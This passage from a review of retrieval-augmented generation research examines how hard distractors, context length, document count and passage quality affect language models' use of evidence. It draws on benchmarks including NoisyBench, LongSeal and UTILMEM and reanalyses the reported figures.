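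First Drop of Ink attributes this to the model having learned all its weights with τ at 1, so that changing τ afterwards disrupts calculations that depend on that value. This is plausible, and the paper cites work in which changing the temperature helped when it was part of training, but it doesn't test the explanation itself. There was probably little to gain anyway. In the example with ten hard distractors, a temperature of 0.9 raises the gold passage's share only from 21% to 23%, because sharpening has little effect when the distractors score 8 and the gold passage scores 9.

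### What removing passages recovers

Filtering out distractors leaves fewer misleading passages and a shorter context. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on all four datasets.

"Filter Hard" starts with a 131,000-token context of 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, then removes hard distractors in steps of about 20,000 tokens until 27,000 tokens are left. "Filter Random" starts with 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages, and removes random passages in the same steps. At the end, hard distractors make up 3% of the Filter Hard context and 97% of the Filter Random one.

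From 131,000 tokens down to 47,000, accuracy rose almost equally in both. Only in the last step did Filter Hard pull ahead. They plot these results without listing scores, but the main experiment includes settings very close to the start, middle and end. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ they look like this:

| Context length | Close to Filter Hard | Close to Filter Random |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 65.5% (80% hard) | 64.0% (20% hard) |
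| 64,000 | 72.5% (60% hard) | 72.5% (40% hard) |
| 32,000 | 83.5% (3% hard) | 74.0% (100% hard) |

Removing random passages gained 10 points, and removing hard distractors gained 18. On these figures, a little over half of the benefit of filtering came with a shorter context, whichever passages were removed, and the rest appeared only when almost no hard distractors were left.

The early agreement is less surprising given the design. At 47,000 tokens the two contexts have nearly the same mixture, with hard distractors making up 44% of one and 56% of the other. At shorter lengths, both are in the flat part of the curve, where even a large difference in the number of hard distractors has little visible effect.

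In a further test, called proportional reduction, Gao and colleagues shrank the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the context shrank, and the three curves largely overlapped. From this, the researchers conclude that length dominates once a context is well contaminated. But the test doesn't isolate length, because shrinking the context at a fixed share also removed about four-fifths of the hard distractors. The overlap is also incomplete in the main experiment, where Llama-3.1-8B at 32,000 tokens on NQ scored 79.5% with 20% hard distractors and 71.5% with 80%, with filler making up the rest.

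Gao and colleagues infer that systems should stop hard distractors from entering the context instead of filtering them out later, but the reader model gets the same context whether a passage was never retrieved or was retrieved and then deleted. Their results do show that a filter that removes only half of the hard distractors will help less than expected. One that cuts the input to a few short extracts, as DeepResearch-Slice does, should benefit from the shorter context even if some misleading extracts get through, provided it keeps the evidence.

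### Length and document count on their own

When a search returns more results, the context gets longer, it contains more separate documents, and more of them are misleading. Any of these three changes could reduce accuracy, and other experiments have tried to vary them one at a time.

To isolate the effect of length, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short maths, coding and multiple-choice problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the information and the final question. "Retrieval" in their title means that the model can recite the information word for word when asked, not that a search engine found it. With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

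They then made the padding progressively less distracting, but even blank space lowered scores. Finally, they masked the padding, so that the model could attend only to the tokens in the short version, now spaced further apart. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 19.6 points on school maths problems and 21.1 on the multiple-choice questions, while Mistral-7B lost 15.1 and 11.8.

Du and colleagues connect this loss to a positional bias that models learn in training, where questions rarely appear so far from the facts they depend on. The competition for attention that Gao and colleagues describe can't cause the loss, because masked tokens don't compete.

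Padding seems to be a much smaller problem for larger models. With blank space as padding, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task and lost nothing on simple sums, while Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. The results for Anthropic's Claude are hard to use because the rows for two tasks are identical and the paper names two versions of the model. The problems also require reasoning more than lookup. On NQ, where one passage contains the answer, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2 points to filler between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

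Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem from the copy alone. On school maths problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-context test.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while holding total length constant. They used MuSiQue, which has 20 Wikipedia paragraphs per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 10. Two to four of the paragraphs contain the facts needed, and the rest are hard distractors. They removed distractors in steps until none were left, each time lengthening the remaining documents with neighbouring text from their Wikipedia pages so that the total length and the position of the evidence stayed about the same.

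Most models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2 and GPT-4o, scored higher with fewer documents, by 5–10% on MuSiQue and 10–20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. The 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 scored about the same however many documents they were given.

This experiment changes the source of the text as well as the number of documents. Text from the evidence's own page replaces text from rival pages, and it may be less misleading or even slightly helpful. Part of the apparent effect of many documents could therefore be an effect of hard distractors. Levy and colleagues call their set-up an approximation. It is also curious that Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected, since the same model did much worse with hard distractors in the tests of Gao and colleagues, perhaps because the contexts there were often far longer.

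*Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications, tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and covers stronger models than the other studies. In most of the experiments, Chroma hid a sentence containing the answer to a question in a long run of essays or research papers, then asked the models that question. One question is about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors mention a professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice.

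In Chroma's tests, one misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The gap widened as the context grew, even though the number of misleading sentences stayed the same. Four sentences are a tiny share of a long context, so this independently supports the idea that a small amount of misleading text is enough to lower accuracy. The support is narrow because Chroma wrote distractors for only one answer sentence per type of text and aimed them precisely at it. BM25 would rarely find four near-copies of the answer.

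When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as utilisation failures, though a user would much rather get no answer than a wrong one.

Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. This effect is separate from those of length, document count and hard distractors, and Chroma doesn't explain it.

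Its most realistic test asked 306 questions about long chat histories, supplying either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version, even when it could reason at length before answering. The comparison confirms that evidence utilisation falls in practice for strong models of mid-2025. Because length and misleading text change together, it doesn't show how much each contributes to the fall.

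### What this means for how much to retrieve

Gao and colleagues advise builders of search systems to put returning fewer misleading passages (precision) ahead of finding the evidence more often (recall). Their results support this only for weak reader models. On NQ, when every distractor was hard, going from about thirty passages to about a thousand lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 74.0% to 32.5%. Leaving aside questions the model answers from memory, retrieving a thousand passages would raise its score only if doing so more than doubled the chance of having the evidence.

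For Qwen3-Next-80B the same change lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 77.5%, so a 14% rise in that chance, from 0.70 to 0.80 for example, would be enough to break even. Better search often achieves this. The advice applies less strongly to stronger readers, and even Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from 2025, is well behind the leading models of late 2026. The position test that Li, Li and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2 can't show whether newer models resist hard distractors, because it used only random ones.

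## Adding distractors when the evidence is complete: NoisyBench, LongSeal and UTILMEM

Gao and colleagues mostly tested small models on short factual questions. Three benchmarks run the same kind of test with stronger models or harder tasks. NoisyBench, from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), adds irrelevant text to existing tests, and the models tested include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LongSeal, part of the *SealQA* set of deliberately awkward search questions (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), hides one useful web page among misleading ones. *UTILMEM* requires long written answers drawn from records of past conversations. The models tested in all three date from 2025 or earlier.

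### Is the evidence really there?

A drop in accuracy is a drop in evidence utilisation only if the gold evidence stays in the context throughout.

NoisyBench has four conditions: no distractors, 100 random documents, 20 random chat histories from a log of real chatbot use, and hard distractors. The distractors come before the question. Lee and colleagues do not explicitly say that the gold passages are present in every condition, but several details suggest it. Without distractors, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 70.0 on MuSiQue. A model of its size could not come close to that from memory, since Jin and colleagues measured 3.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

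Two printed examples suggest that the context still contains the evidence when distractors are present. One asks who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. Its context includes online comments celebrating Taylor Swift's four wins, but also a passage naming the sound engineer Serban Ghenea, who has five. In the other, the model's reasoning leads it to disregard a document that gives the elevation of the right town. The evidence is probably present for the rest of the 2,766 questions too, but two examples are too few to establish that.

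LongSeal always includes a gold page, but that page may not contain all the evidence a question needs. Pham and colleagues let question writers cite one or more supporting pages, and LongSeal supplies only one. Their question about how many offices Google has opened in certain regions since January 2022 depends on both an old and a current version of a list. With 30 misleading pages, 3.3% of the prompts were too long for two of the four models, so those models may not have received all the evidence.

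*UTILMEM* offers the strongest guarantee that the evidence is complete. A model first writes a reference answer using only the designated evidence conversations. All of those conversations stay in the context when distractors are added, so the evidence behind the reference answer is still available.

### Short answers

NoisyBench mixes question answering with logic puzzles, tests of social bias and tool use, so its overall average is a poor measure of search performance. The headline fall of up to 80% is in the harmonic mean of scores on eleven tasks, which depends heavily on the lowest score. The model with that fall, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scores 0.8% on one tool-use task. Without that task, its fall is 51%.

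Three of the eleven tasks are question answering: MuSiQue, SealQA and MultihopRAG, another set of questions that need several documents. Each cell below lists four scores in order: no distractors, random documents, random chats and hard distractors.

| Model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 / 85.0 / 84.9 / 37.4 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 82.8 / 33.0 | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.8 / 64.0 |
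| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 / 73.7 / 69.4 / 45.5 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 71.0 / 31.0 | 64.4 / 57.2 / 59.6 / 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 / 64.0 / 63.5 / 22.2 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 62.3 / 28.0 | 54.4 / 50.2 / 52.7 / 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 / 68.0 / 60.4 / 16.2 | 75.8 / 66.0 / 61.6 / 29.0 | 52.8 / 41.2 / 44.4 / 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 / 45.0 / 47.2 / 8.1 | 73.0 / 71.0 / 60.5 / 26.0 | 36.0 / 32.3 / 33.0 / 21.1 |
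| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 72.3 / 67.2 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 65.3 / 63.3 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 50.7 / 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 / 74.0 / 69.4 / 64.3 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 71.3 / 72.4 | 60.4 / 53.4 / 53.5 / 37.6 |

Lee and colleagues report these scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and set k to 8 unless the original benchmark specifies another number. A question that a model answers correctly one time in four scores 0.90, so pass@k can hide a model becoming less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.4 on MuSiQue means that for about 63% of the questions, eight attempts would not produce a single right answer.

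Every kind of distractor lowered all 21 scores. The median loss was 7 points for random documents, 7 for random chats and 23 for hard distractors. Distractors clearly lower scores, but the size of the loss from hard distractors is much less clear.

On MultihopRAG, five models lost 37–51 points to hard distractors, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost 7 and 5. MuSiQue shows the same split. Model strength doesn't explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the five. Lee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through the same outside hosting service, and the other models through Google's service or on their own machines. In their later training experiments, Qwen3-30B scored 61.0 on MultihopRAG and 46.5 on MuSiQue with hard distractors before any training, but the table above has 28.0 and 22.2 for what appears to be the same model. A difference in set-up probably accounts for part of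 the gap.

It is also unclear what the hard distractors were. The main text describes all of them as synthetic, but the appendix states that the question-answering tasks use the original datasets' own hard distractors. If the appendix is right, a 50-point loss on MuSiQue is surprising, because when Levy and colleagues removed that dataset's own distractors and kept the context length constant, most of their models improved by only 5–10%.

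SealQA reports almost the reverse ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed, while gpt-oss-120b lost 23 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 19. Lee and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but it is evidence against treating robustness as a fixed property of a model that carries over between datasets.

LongSeal is easier to interpret because it uses real web pages and reports ordinary accuracy. Pham and colleagues collected misleading pages by searching Google with each question, with three related queries, and with results limited to pages from before 2023. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove any page from which a reader might infer the answer. The table shows accuracy on 254 questions with the gold page placed first.

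| Misleading pages | Average prompt (tokens) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27,600 | 32.7% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 54,500 | 29.9% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 70,100 | 29.5% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

GPT-4.1-mini lost about eight right answers out of 254 between the top row and the bottom, which could be chance. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply. With 20 or more misleading pages, it scored below the 9.1% it achieved with no documents, even though the right page came first. Ordinary search results, which may not contain the evidence, can also make a model less accurate than it is from memory. When Pham and colleagues put Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0%, with the largest losses on older and unchanging facts. In LongSeal, adding pages also lengthens the prompt, so the design can't separate the effect of prompt length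 from that of the number of pages.

The position of the gold page made little difference. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied only slightly from the first position to the last, and Llama-4-Scout did a little better when the page came late. This adds to the test that Li, Li and colleagues ran on newer models, which used random distractors rather than hard ones. The two weakest models' results are not evidence about position, because scores of 2–6% are too low to show a dip in the middle.

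Much of the difficulty in LongSeal has nothing to do with distractors. Given only the gold page, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 49.2%, OpenAI's o3-mini 56.7% and Llama-4-Scout 33.5%. Five researchers who received one page with the answer and four misleading ones averaged 50.4% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best of them reached 72%. Some questions rest on a false premise and others require counting rows in a table, so having the right page does not guarantee a correct answer. Of the models with a gold-only score, only Llama-4-Scout was also tested on LongSeal, and Pham and colleagues plot its results without listing the numbers. How much the first twelve misleading pages reduce accuracy is therefore unknown.

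### Long answers from conversation memory

*UTILMEM* questions have no single short answer. A typical one asks the assistant to combine every symptom, lab value and training change from months of fitness conversations into an update for a doctor. The evidence for a question is spread over a median of 3–6 conversations, depending on the subject.

Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, score each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference answer, which counts as 10 by definition. The benchmark then rescales the mean score to run from 0 to 100:

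normalised robustness = (mean score − 1) / 9 × 100

For the distractor test, the researchers fixed recall at 1.0 by putting all the evidence conversations in the context, then mixed in up to 40 others in random order. "Strong" noise consists of conversations that share vocabulary with the evidence but concern something else, and "weak" noise consists of unrelated conversations. These are larger versions of hard and random distractors, since each is a whole conversation.

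| Answering model | 10 strong | 10 weak | 40 strong | Answers scoring 6 or less, 40 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.2 | 66.8 | 47.4 | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.1 | 71.3 | 57.2 | 53.2% |

The 75% noise tolerance is the number of distractors at which normalised robustness has fallen to 75. With strong noise, it is 1.5 for Qwen3-30B, 1.7 for Qwen3-235B and 2.2 for Qwen3-Max. Marginal damage is the number of points lost per added distractor over a given interval. Qwen3-Max lost 36.9 points over the first ten strong distractors, or 3.7 each, and 5.9 points over the next thirty, or 0.2 each. Gao and colleagues derived the same pattern of steep early loss and a flat tail from attention, though the task here is quite different.

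The score for zero distractors, though, comes from a lightly reworded copy of the reference answer rather than a new answer from the model. The researchers had a judge model do the rewording because the tested model runs without randomness, so giving it the evidence alone would reproduce the reference answer almost word for word. Adding any conversation makes the model write a new answer, which may organise the material differently or leave out a detail that the reference included. Some of the loss attributed to the first one or two distractors may therefore come from writing a second answer. A fairer starting point would be an independent answer written from the same clean evidence.

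The results with weak noise support this suspicion. Adding ten unrelated conversations lowered scores by about 30 points, a large drop for text that nobody would confuse with the evidence. The gap between strong and weak noise is a safer measure of the harm caused by similarity to the evidence. With ten distractors, this gap is 18.6 points for Qwen3-30B, 10.4 for Qwen3-235B and 8.2 for Qwen3-Max. With forty, it nearly disappears for Qwen3-Max, which scored 57.2 with strong noise, while the three models scored roughly 57–60 with weak noise.

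A 25% loss is also milder than it sounds. Normalised robustness of 75 corresponds to a mean score of 7.75. In the judges' instructions, an 8 means only minor drift from the reference, and a 7 means one noticeable issue with the core facts and conclusion intact. A tolerance of two conversations therefore means that two are enough to make an answer somewhat worse, but not wrong. The last column of the table is more worrying. With forty strong distractors, every model scored 6 or less on more than half of its answers, a loss that would matter to the user.

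The benchmark results also suggest that shrinking the context may not solve the problem. Mem0, a memory system that condenses conversations into short facts as it stores them, scored 17.3 on the same scale when it had to find the evidence itself, while systems that retrieved the original text scored about 59. The benchmark includes only questions whose answers got worse when the researchers removed conversations. This favours systems that preserve detail, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 40 points.

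### What a distractor written by a language model represents

LongSeal uses misleading pages found through Google, and UTILMEM uses distractors written by a language model. Lee and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write distractors for NoisyBench, at least for the tasks outside question answering. Synthetic text is cheap to produce, and researchers can choose how similar it is to the evidence and check that no distractor contains the answer. Lee and colleagues ran two such checks and discarded 2.7% of their material.

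People write web pages for their own purposes, and a search engine returns those that match the query. Lee and colleagues instead instructed their model to write a long document that makes the problem harder and increases "cognitive load", so the result is closer to a stress test than to a sample of search results. One distractor in *UTILMEM*, paired with a question about half-marathon training, describes a robotic rover's field test as a "2:30 run". A person would dismiss it immediately, whereas LongSeal's pages can contain plausible wrong answers to the question.

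Invented text meant as a distractor can also be hard to distinguish from evidence for another answer. One NoisyBench question names two parents who refused to sign a school form and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. In the hard condition, the model picks one of them, relying on an invented story in which she accepts her husband's view. NoisyBench marks this as a failure, but a reader who took the story as part of the context would have had some reason to answer that way. The example comes from a test of social bias, so it doesn't directly affect the question-answering scores.

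### More reasoning and more tools

To test whether longer reasoning helps models tell evidence from distractors, Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and grouped the answers by length. With hard distractors, longer reasoning was associated with worse answers on every task they tested. Without distractors, it was associated with better answers on MuSiQue and one of the tool-use tasks, and with worse answers on two others.

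This comparison doesn't show that thinking longer causes the errors. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a model that has already followed a false lead may reason longer as it tries to make sense of it. A related measurement fits either explanation. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the amount of reasoning rose, whereas longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs. The extra reasoning seems to come from examining material that looks relevant.

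A cleaner test is to vary the amount of reasoning directly, as Pham and colleagues did with OpenAI's reasoning models on the 111 hardest SealQA questions. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. One question is worth 0.9 points, so o4-mini's decline amounts to two questions. More effort brought no reliable gain but showed little sign of doing harm. The models also ran their own searches, so some of the errors will have been failures to find the evidence.

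Lee and colleagues then gave the models tools, including a retriever and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. These agents beat the plain models on clean input but did worse than them in all three noisy conditions. The proposed explanation is that agents trust what their tools return, carry mistaken ideas from one step into the next, and are led by misleading text to keep calling the retriever, which brings in more irrelevant material. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test its parts separately. The noise was also in the prompt from the start, whereas a search agent collects distractors through its own queries, which may also bring in the evidence.

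### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues found that changing the prompt rarely helped and that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, usually made performance worse. For example, it lowered Qwen3-4B's MuSiQue score with random documents from 60.4 to 28.7. Methods that use a language model to tidy the instructions or keep notes brought small gains at best, partly because that model was also vulnerable to noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

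Reinforcement learning did better. A model attempts a question several times, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a reward. The usual outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is the same for a correct answer drawn from the evidence and one recalled from memory, so it does not distinguish u from v in the accounting identity.

The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a reward for an intermediate step, in which the model must copy or paraphrase the useful information it has found into a marked part of its output. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if this text matches a reference text and 0 if it doesn't. The training set, NoisyInstruct, mixes questions with and without distractors. For questions that have no source document, the reference consists of hints, written by a language model, that help without giving away the answer.

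For question answering with hard distractors, each cell gives the score before training, after training with the outcome reward alone, and after training with RARE added.

| Model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 / 22.4 / 20.5 | 29.0 / 28.0 / 32.0 | 33.1 / 31.8 / 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 / 34.3 / 30.3 | 26.0 / 47.0 / 45.0 | 21.1 / 26.9 / 22.8 |
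| Qwen3-30B | 46.5 / 50.3 / 51.9 | 61.0 / 63.3 / 65.3 | 37.5 / 40.5 / 42.5 |

The middle row has the largest gains, and there the outcome reward alone scored higher than RARE on all three datasets. Across all 27 question-answering comparisons between the two rewards, including those in the two random conditions, RARE scored higher in 17, the same in 2 and lower in 8. Its average advantage is 1.9 points, half of which comes from Qwen3-4B with random chats. RARE's average gain over the untrained models is 3.3 points.

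RARE consistently beats the outcome reward on the average over all eleven tasks but not on question answering, although Lee and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent overall. Their reported 55% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents also looks like a mistake, because the eleven scores in that row average 44.7 instead of the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. During training, RARE reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor, so it may change how models read, but the evidence that this produces more right answers in question answering is modest.

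### Does random text help or hurt?

NoisyBench includes random documents, and earlier studies disagree about their effect. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) found that hard distractors lowered accuracy, as later studies have also found, but that adding random documents could raise it by up to 35% in relative terms, or about seven percentage points. That figure comes from a set-up with ordinary search results, where the gold document might be missing. Their test with the gold document guaranteed also showed gains in some settings. In November 2024, however, researchers at Intel Labs reported that adding noisy documents lowered accuracy.

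The original experiments used compressed versions of four small models, with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The program cut off each response after 15 tokens and marked it correct if it contained an accepted string. A response that began with a preamble could therefore be marked wrong because it was cut off before the answer, and a "NO-RES" reply was also marked wrong.

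*The Powerless Noise* reproduced the gain from random text under those conditions and then relaxed them. It used the chat format the models had been trained on, allowed 100 tokens, reworded the instruction and added four newer models. Accuracy with the gold document alone rose, and the benefit of random text disappeared for several of the newer models and weakened substantially for Llama 3. Many of the original errors had come from truncated or malformed answers. The most likely explanation is that the restrictive set-up lowered baseline accuracy, and that random text changed how the models responded to the instructions more than how well they read.

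The amount of text also matters. The original models could take in only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, enough for a few dozen short passages at most. Adding 100 random documents lowered the score in all 21 of NoisyBench's question-answering comparisons. In the long contexts that Gao and colleagues tested, random passages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score a little and Qwen2.5-7B's a great deal. There is no good evidence that random text helps models released since 2024. A little may do no harm, but a lot lowers the score by anything from a few points to a large part of its value, depending on the model.

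## Small models given the right passage

Distractors can only reduce a model's existing ability to use evidence. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer have very little of this ability. A passage containing the answer rarely helped them, and adding any passages made them get many questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory. If this is true, it matters a good deal, because developers like to run small models on phones and cheap hardware and use search to supply the facts the models lack.

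### The experiment

Pandey tested SmolLM2-360M (360 million parameters), three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from NQ and 500 from HotpotQA. The models answered without documents, with BM25 results and with results from a dense retriever. The collection held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia. The dense retriever put a passage with the answer in its top five for 24.5% of the questions. (The paper prints 16.3%, an average that includes zeros from PopQA, which Pandey dropped because no search found any of its answers.)

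For the oracle condition, Pandey searched the same collection for a passage containing an accepted answer and ranked it first. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover only those. Llama-3.1-8B had no oracle condition and was tested on only 200 NQ questions, scoring 24.0% without documents and 16.5–17.5% with search results.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of documents on a model, because it stays the same if they correct ten wrong answers and make ten correct ones wrong. Pandey therefore sorted the questions separately for each model into "known" questions, which the model answered correctly without documents, and "unknown" questions, which it didn't. Known questions made up 18.5% of the total for the 7B model, 13.6% for the 3B model, 9.0% for the 1.5B model and 1.3% for the 360M model.

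By construction, each model scores 100% on its known questions and 0% on its unknown ones when it has no documents. This is what happened when it had them, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Unknown questions, dense retrieval | Unknown questions, oracle | Known questions, dense retrieval | Known questions, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.0% [5.9–10.2] | 14.6% [11.9–17.6] | 48.8% [41.0–56.6] | 58.4% [51.2–65.7] |
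| 3B | 6.2% [4.4–8.1] | 12.8% [10.5–15.5] | 46.4% [36.8–55.2] | 54.4% [45.6–62.4] |
| 1.5B | 4.6% [3.0–6.3] | 10.0% [7.8–12.2] | 36.0% [26.7–46.5] | 43.0% [32.6–53.5] |
| 360M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With an oracle passage, the 7B model still failed on about 85% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. It also got wrong 41.6% of the questions it could answer from memory when given the oracle passage, and 51.2% with ordinary retrieval. The 360M model could answer only 11 questions from memory, so its figures for that group mean little.

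### The net effect of adding documents

Documents help overall if the new right answers outnumber the spoiled ones. Let g be the share of unknown questions that documents turn right, and l the share of known questions that they turn wrong. Then:

Net change in accuracy = P(unknown)·g − P(known)·l

For the 7B model, the net effect of dense retrieval is (0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5, or about −3 percentage points. In 1,000 questions, the model would gain about 65 right answers and lose about 95. The net effect was negative at every model size. With oracle passages, the 7B model gains 4.2 points, so better retrieval would add about seven points even on Pandey's numbers. That fits poorly with the conclusion that retrieval quality isn't the bottleneck.

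Whether retrieval helps overall also depends on how much the model already knows. If the 7B model had known only 10% of the questions, the same rates of gain and loss would have given (0.9 × 8.0) − (0.1 × 51.2), a gain of about 2 points. Retrieval could therefore have helped overall on a harder set of questions.

However, the calculation mixes two sets of questions. The rates of gain and loss come from the 756 questions with an oracle passage, while the weight of 0.185 appears to come from all 1,000. The paper's error counts are consistent with 166 of the 756 questions, or 22%, being classed as known for the 7B model. With 22% as the weight, the net effect is about −5 points for dense retrieval and +2 for the oracle.

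The accounting identity groups questions by whether the search succeeded, while Pandey's formula groups them by whether the model could already answer from memory, but both give the same overall accuracy. In the oracle condition, where accuracy equals u, the 7B model's u is (0.22 × 58.4%) + (0.78 × 14.6%), or 24.2%, only slightly above the 22.0% it scored from memory.

A smaller test on the 3B model supplies every term of the identity. Pandey gave the model 200 questions with dense retrieval and three prompts, and reported accuracy separately for questions where the retrieved text did and didn't contain the answer. The scores imply that the text contained the answer for 70 questions and didn't for the other 130.

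| Prompt | Answer in context | Answer not in context | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 37.1% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Told to answer from the context | 27.1% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| Told to use the context only if it helps | 28.6% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Given the passages as reference material | 18.6% | 3.8% | 9.0% |

In the second row, r is 0.35, u is 0.271 and v is 0.038, and 0.35 × 0.271 + 0.65 × 0.038 gives the observed 12.0%. The model scored 10.0% on the same questions from memory, well above v, so closed-book accuracy would be a poor substitute for v here.

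The gap between u and v, about 23 points, exaggerates how much each extra successful retrieval would help on the remaining questions, because the retriever had found answers mainly for the easier questions. Even with no documents, the model scored 27 points higher on the 70 questions where the retriever had found the answer than on the rest.

### Why a model loses answers it knew

Pandey offers three possible causes: the extra text draws attention away from the question, the instruction to use the context overrides the model's memory, or small models attend too much to whatever comes first. The study doesn't settle which is right.

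Instructions can have this effect. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the context was about six points less accurate with clean retrieved passages than with none. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents, but with documents it replied that it had too little information. When it received three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

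But Pandey's 3B model did no better when the prompt allowed it to ignore the context. Pandey counts this as partial evidence for the instruction explanation, but it is evidence against it, since permission to use memory should have restored the lost answers. The test is small and covers only one model. Where the context lacked the answer, the model got 5 of 130 questions right instead of 13.

Pandey also concludes that below 7B the presence of text causes the damage, whatever its quality, because the difference between oracle and dense passages was not statistically significant for the 1.5B and 3B models. Yet oracle passages preserved 7.0 points more known answers than dense ones at 1.5B, 8.0 at 3B and 9.6 at 7B. These differences are similar, but the smaller models knew the answers to fewer questions, which makes a difference of that size harder to detect.

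Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, because one correct reply is enough to make a question "known". Any change of prompt would make some of those guesses wrong. A second closed-book run with a reworded prompt would have shown how many. The net effect is unaffected, because it equals the difference in overall accuracy however the questions are sorted.

This harm also appears in other systems, though the net effect can be positive. *Return or Revise?* (2026) studied systems that revise a draft answer using retrieved passages. With one dense retriever, revision corrected 9.32% of drafts and made 3.05% wrong, a net gain of 6.27 points. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, revision made 16.5% of the correct drafts wrong, or 21.1% after a reranker reordered the passages.

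Using documents only on questions the model can't answer without them would avoid these losses. For Pandey's 7B model, it would turn the 3-point loss into a 6.5-point gain. In practice, the system has to predict which questions those are. *Return or Revise?* trained a policy to make a similar choice, but the policy gained only 0.98–1.53 of a possible 3.05–3.33 points.

### How the models failed

Four models produced 2,588 wrong answers in the oracle condition across known and unknown questions. Pandey sorted them into six categories with automated rules, and a manual review of 96 samples gave 89% agreement.

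The largest category is "irrelevant generation", in which the answer has no meaningful overlap with the passage. It accounts for 61% of the 7B model's failures, 73% of the 3B model's and 64% of the 1.5B model's. When asked what country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as a body of water. All 756 of the 360M model's answers fall into this category. These answers make up more than a quarter of all errors, so any percentage pooled across the models would partly reflect the 360M model's incoherent text.

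Refusals make up 20% of the 1.5B model's failures, 7% of the 3B model's and 24% of the 7B model's. Pandey attributes this uneven pattern to differences in how the Qwen models learned to follow instructions. Other failures include naming the wrong person from the passage, such as giving Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*.

Pandey interprets irrelevant generation as a sign that models ignore the context completely, but the category measures overlap in the output, so it can't show that. A model might read a passage, find nothing in it about the question and guess badly.

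### Does 14.6% measure reading?

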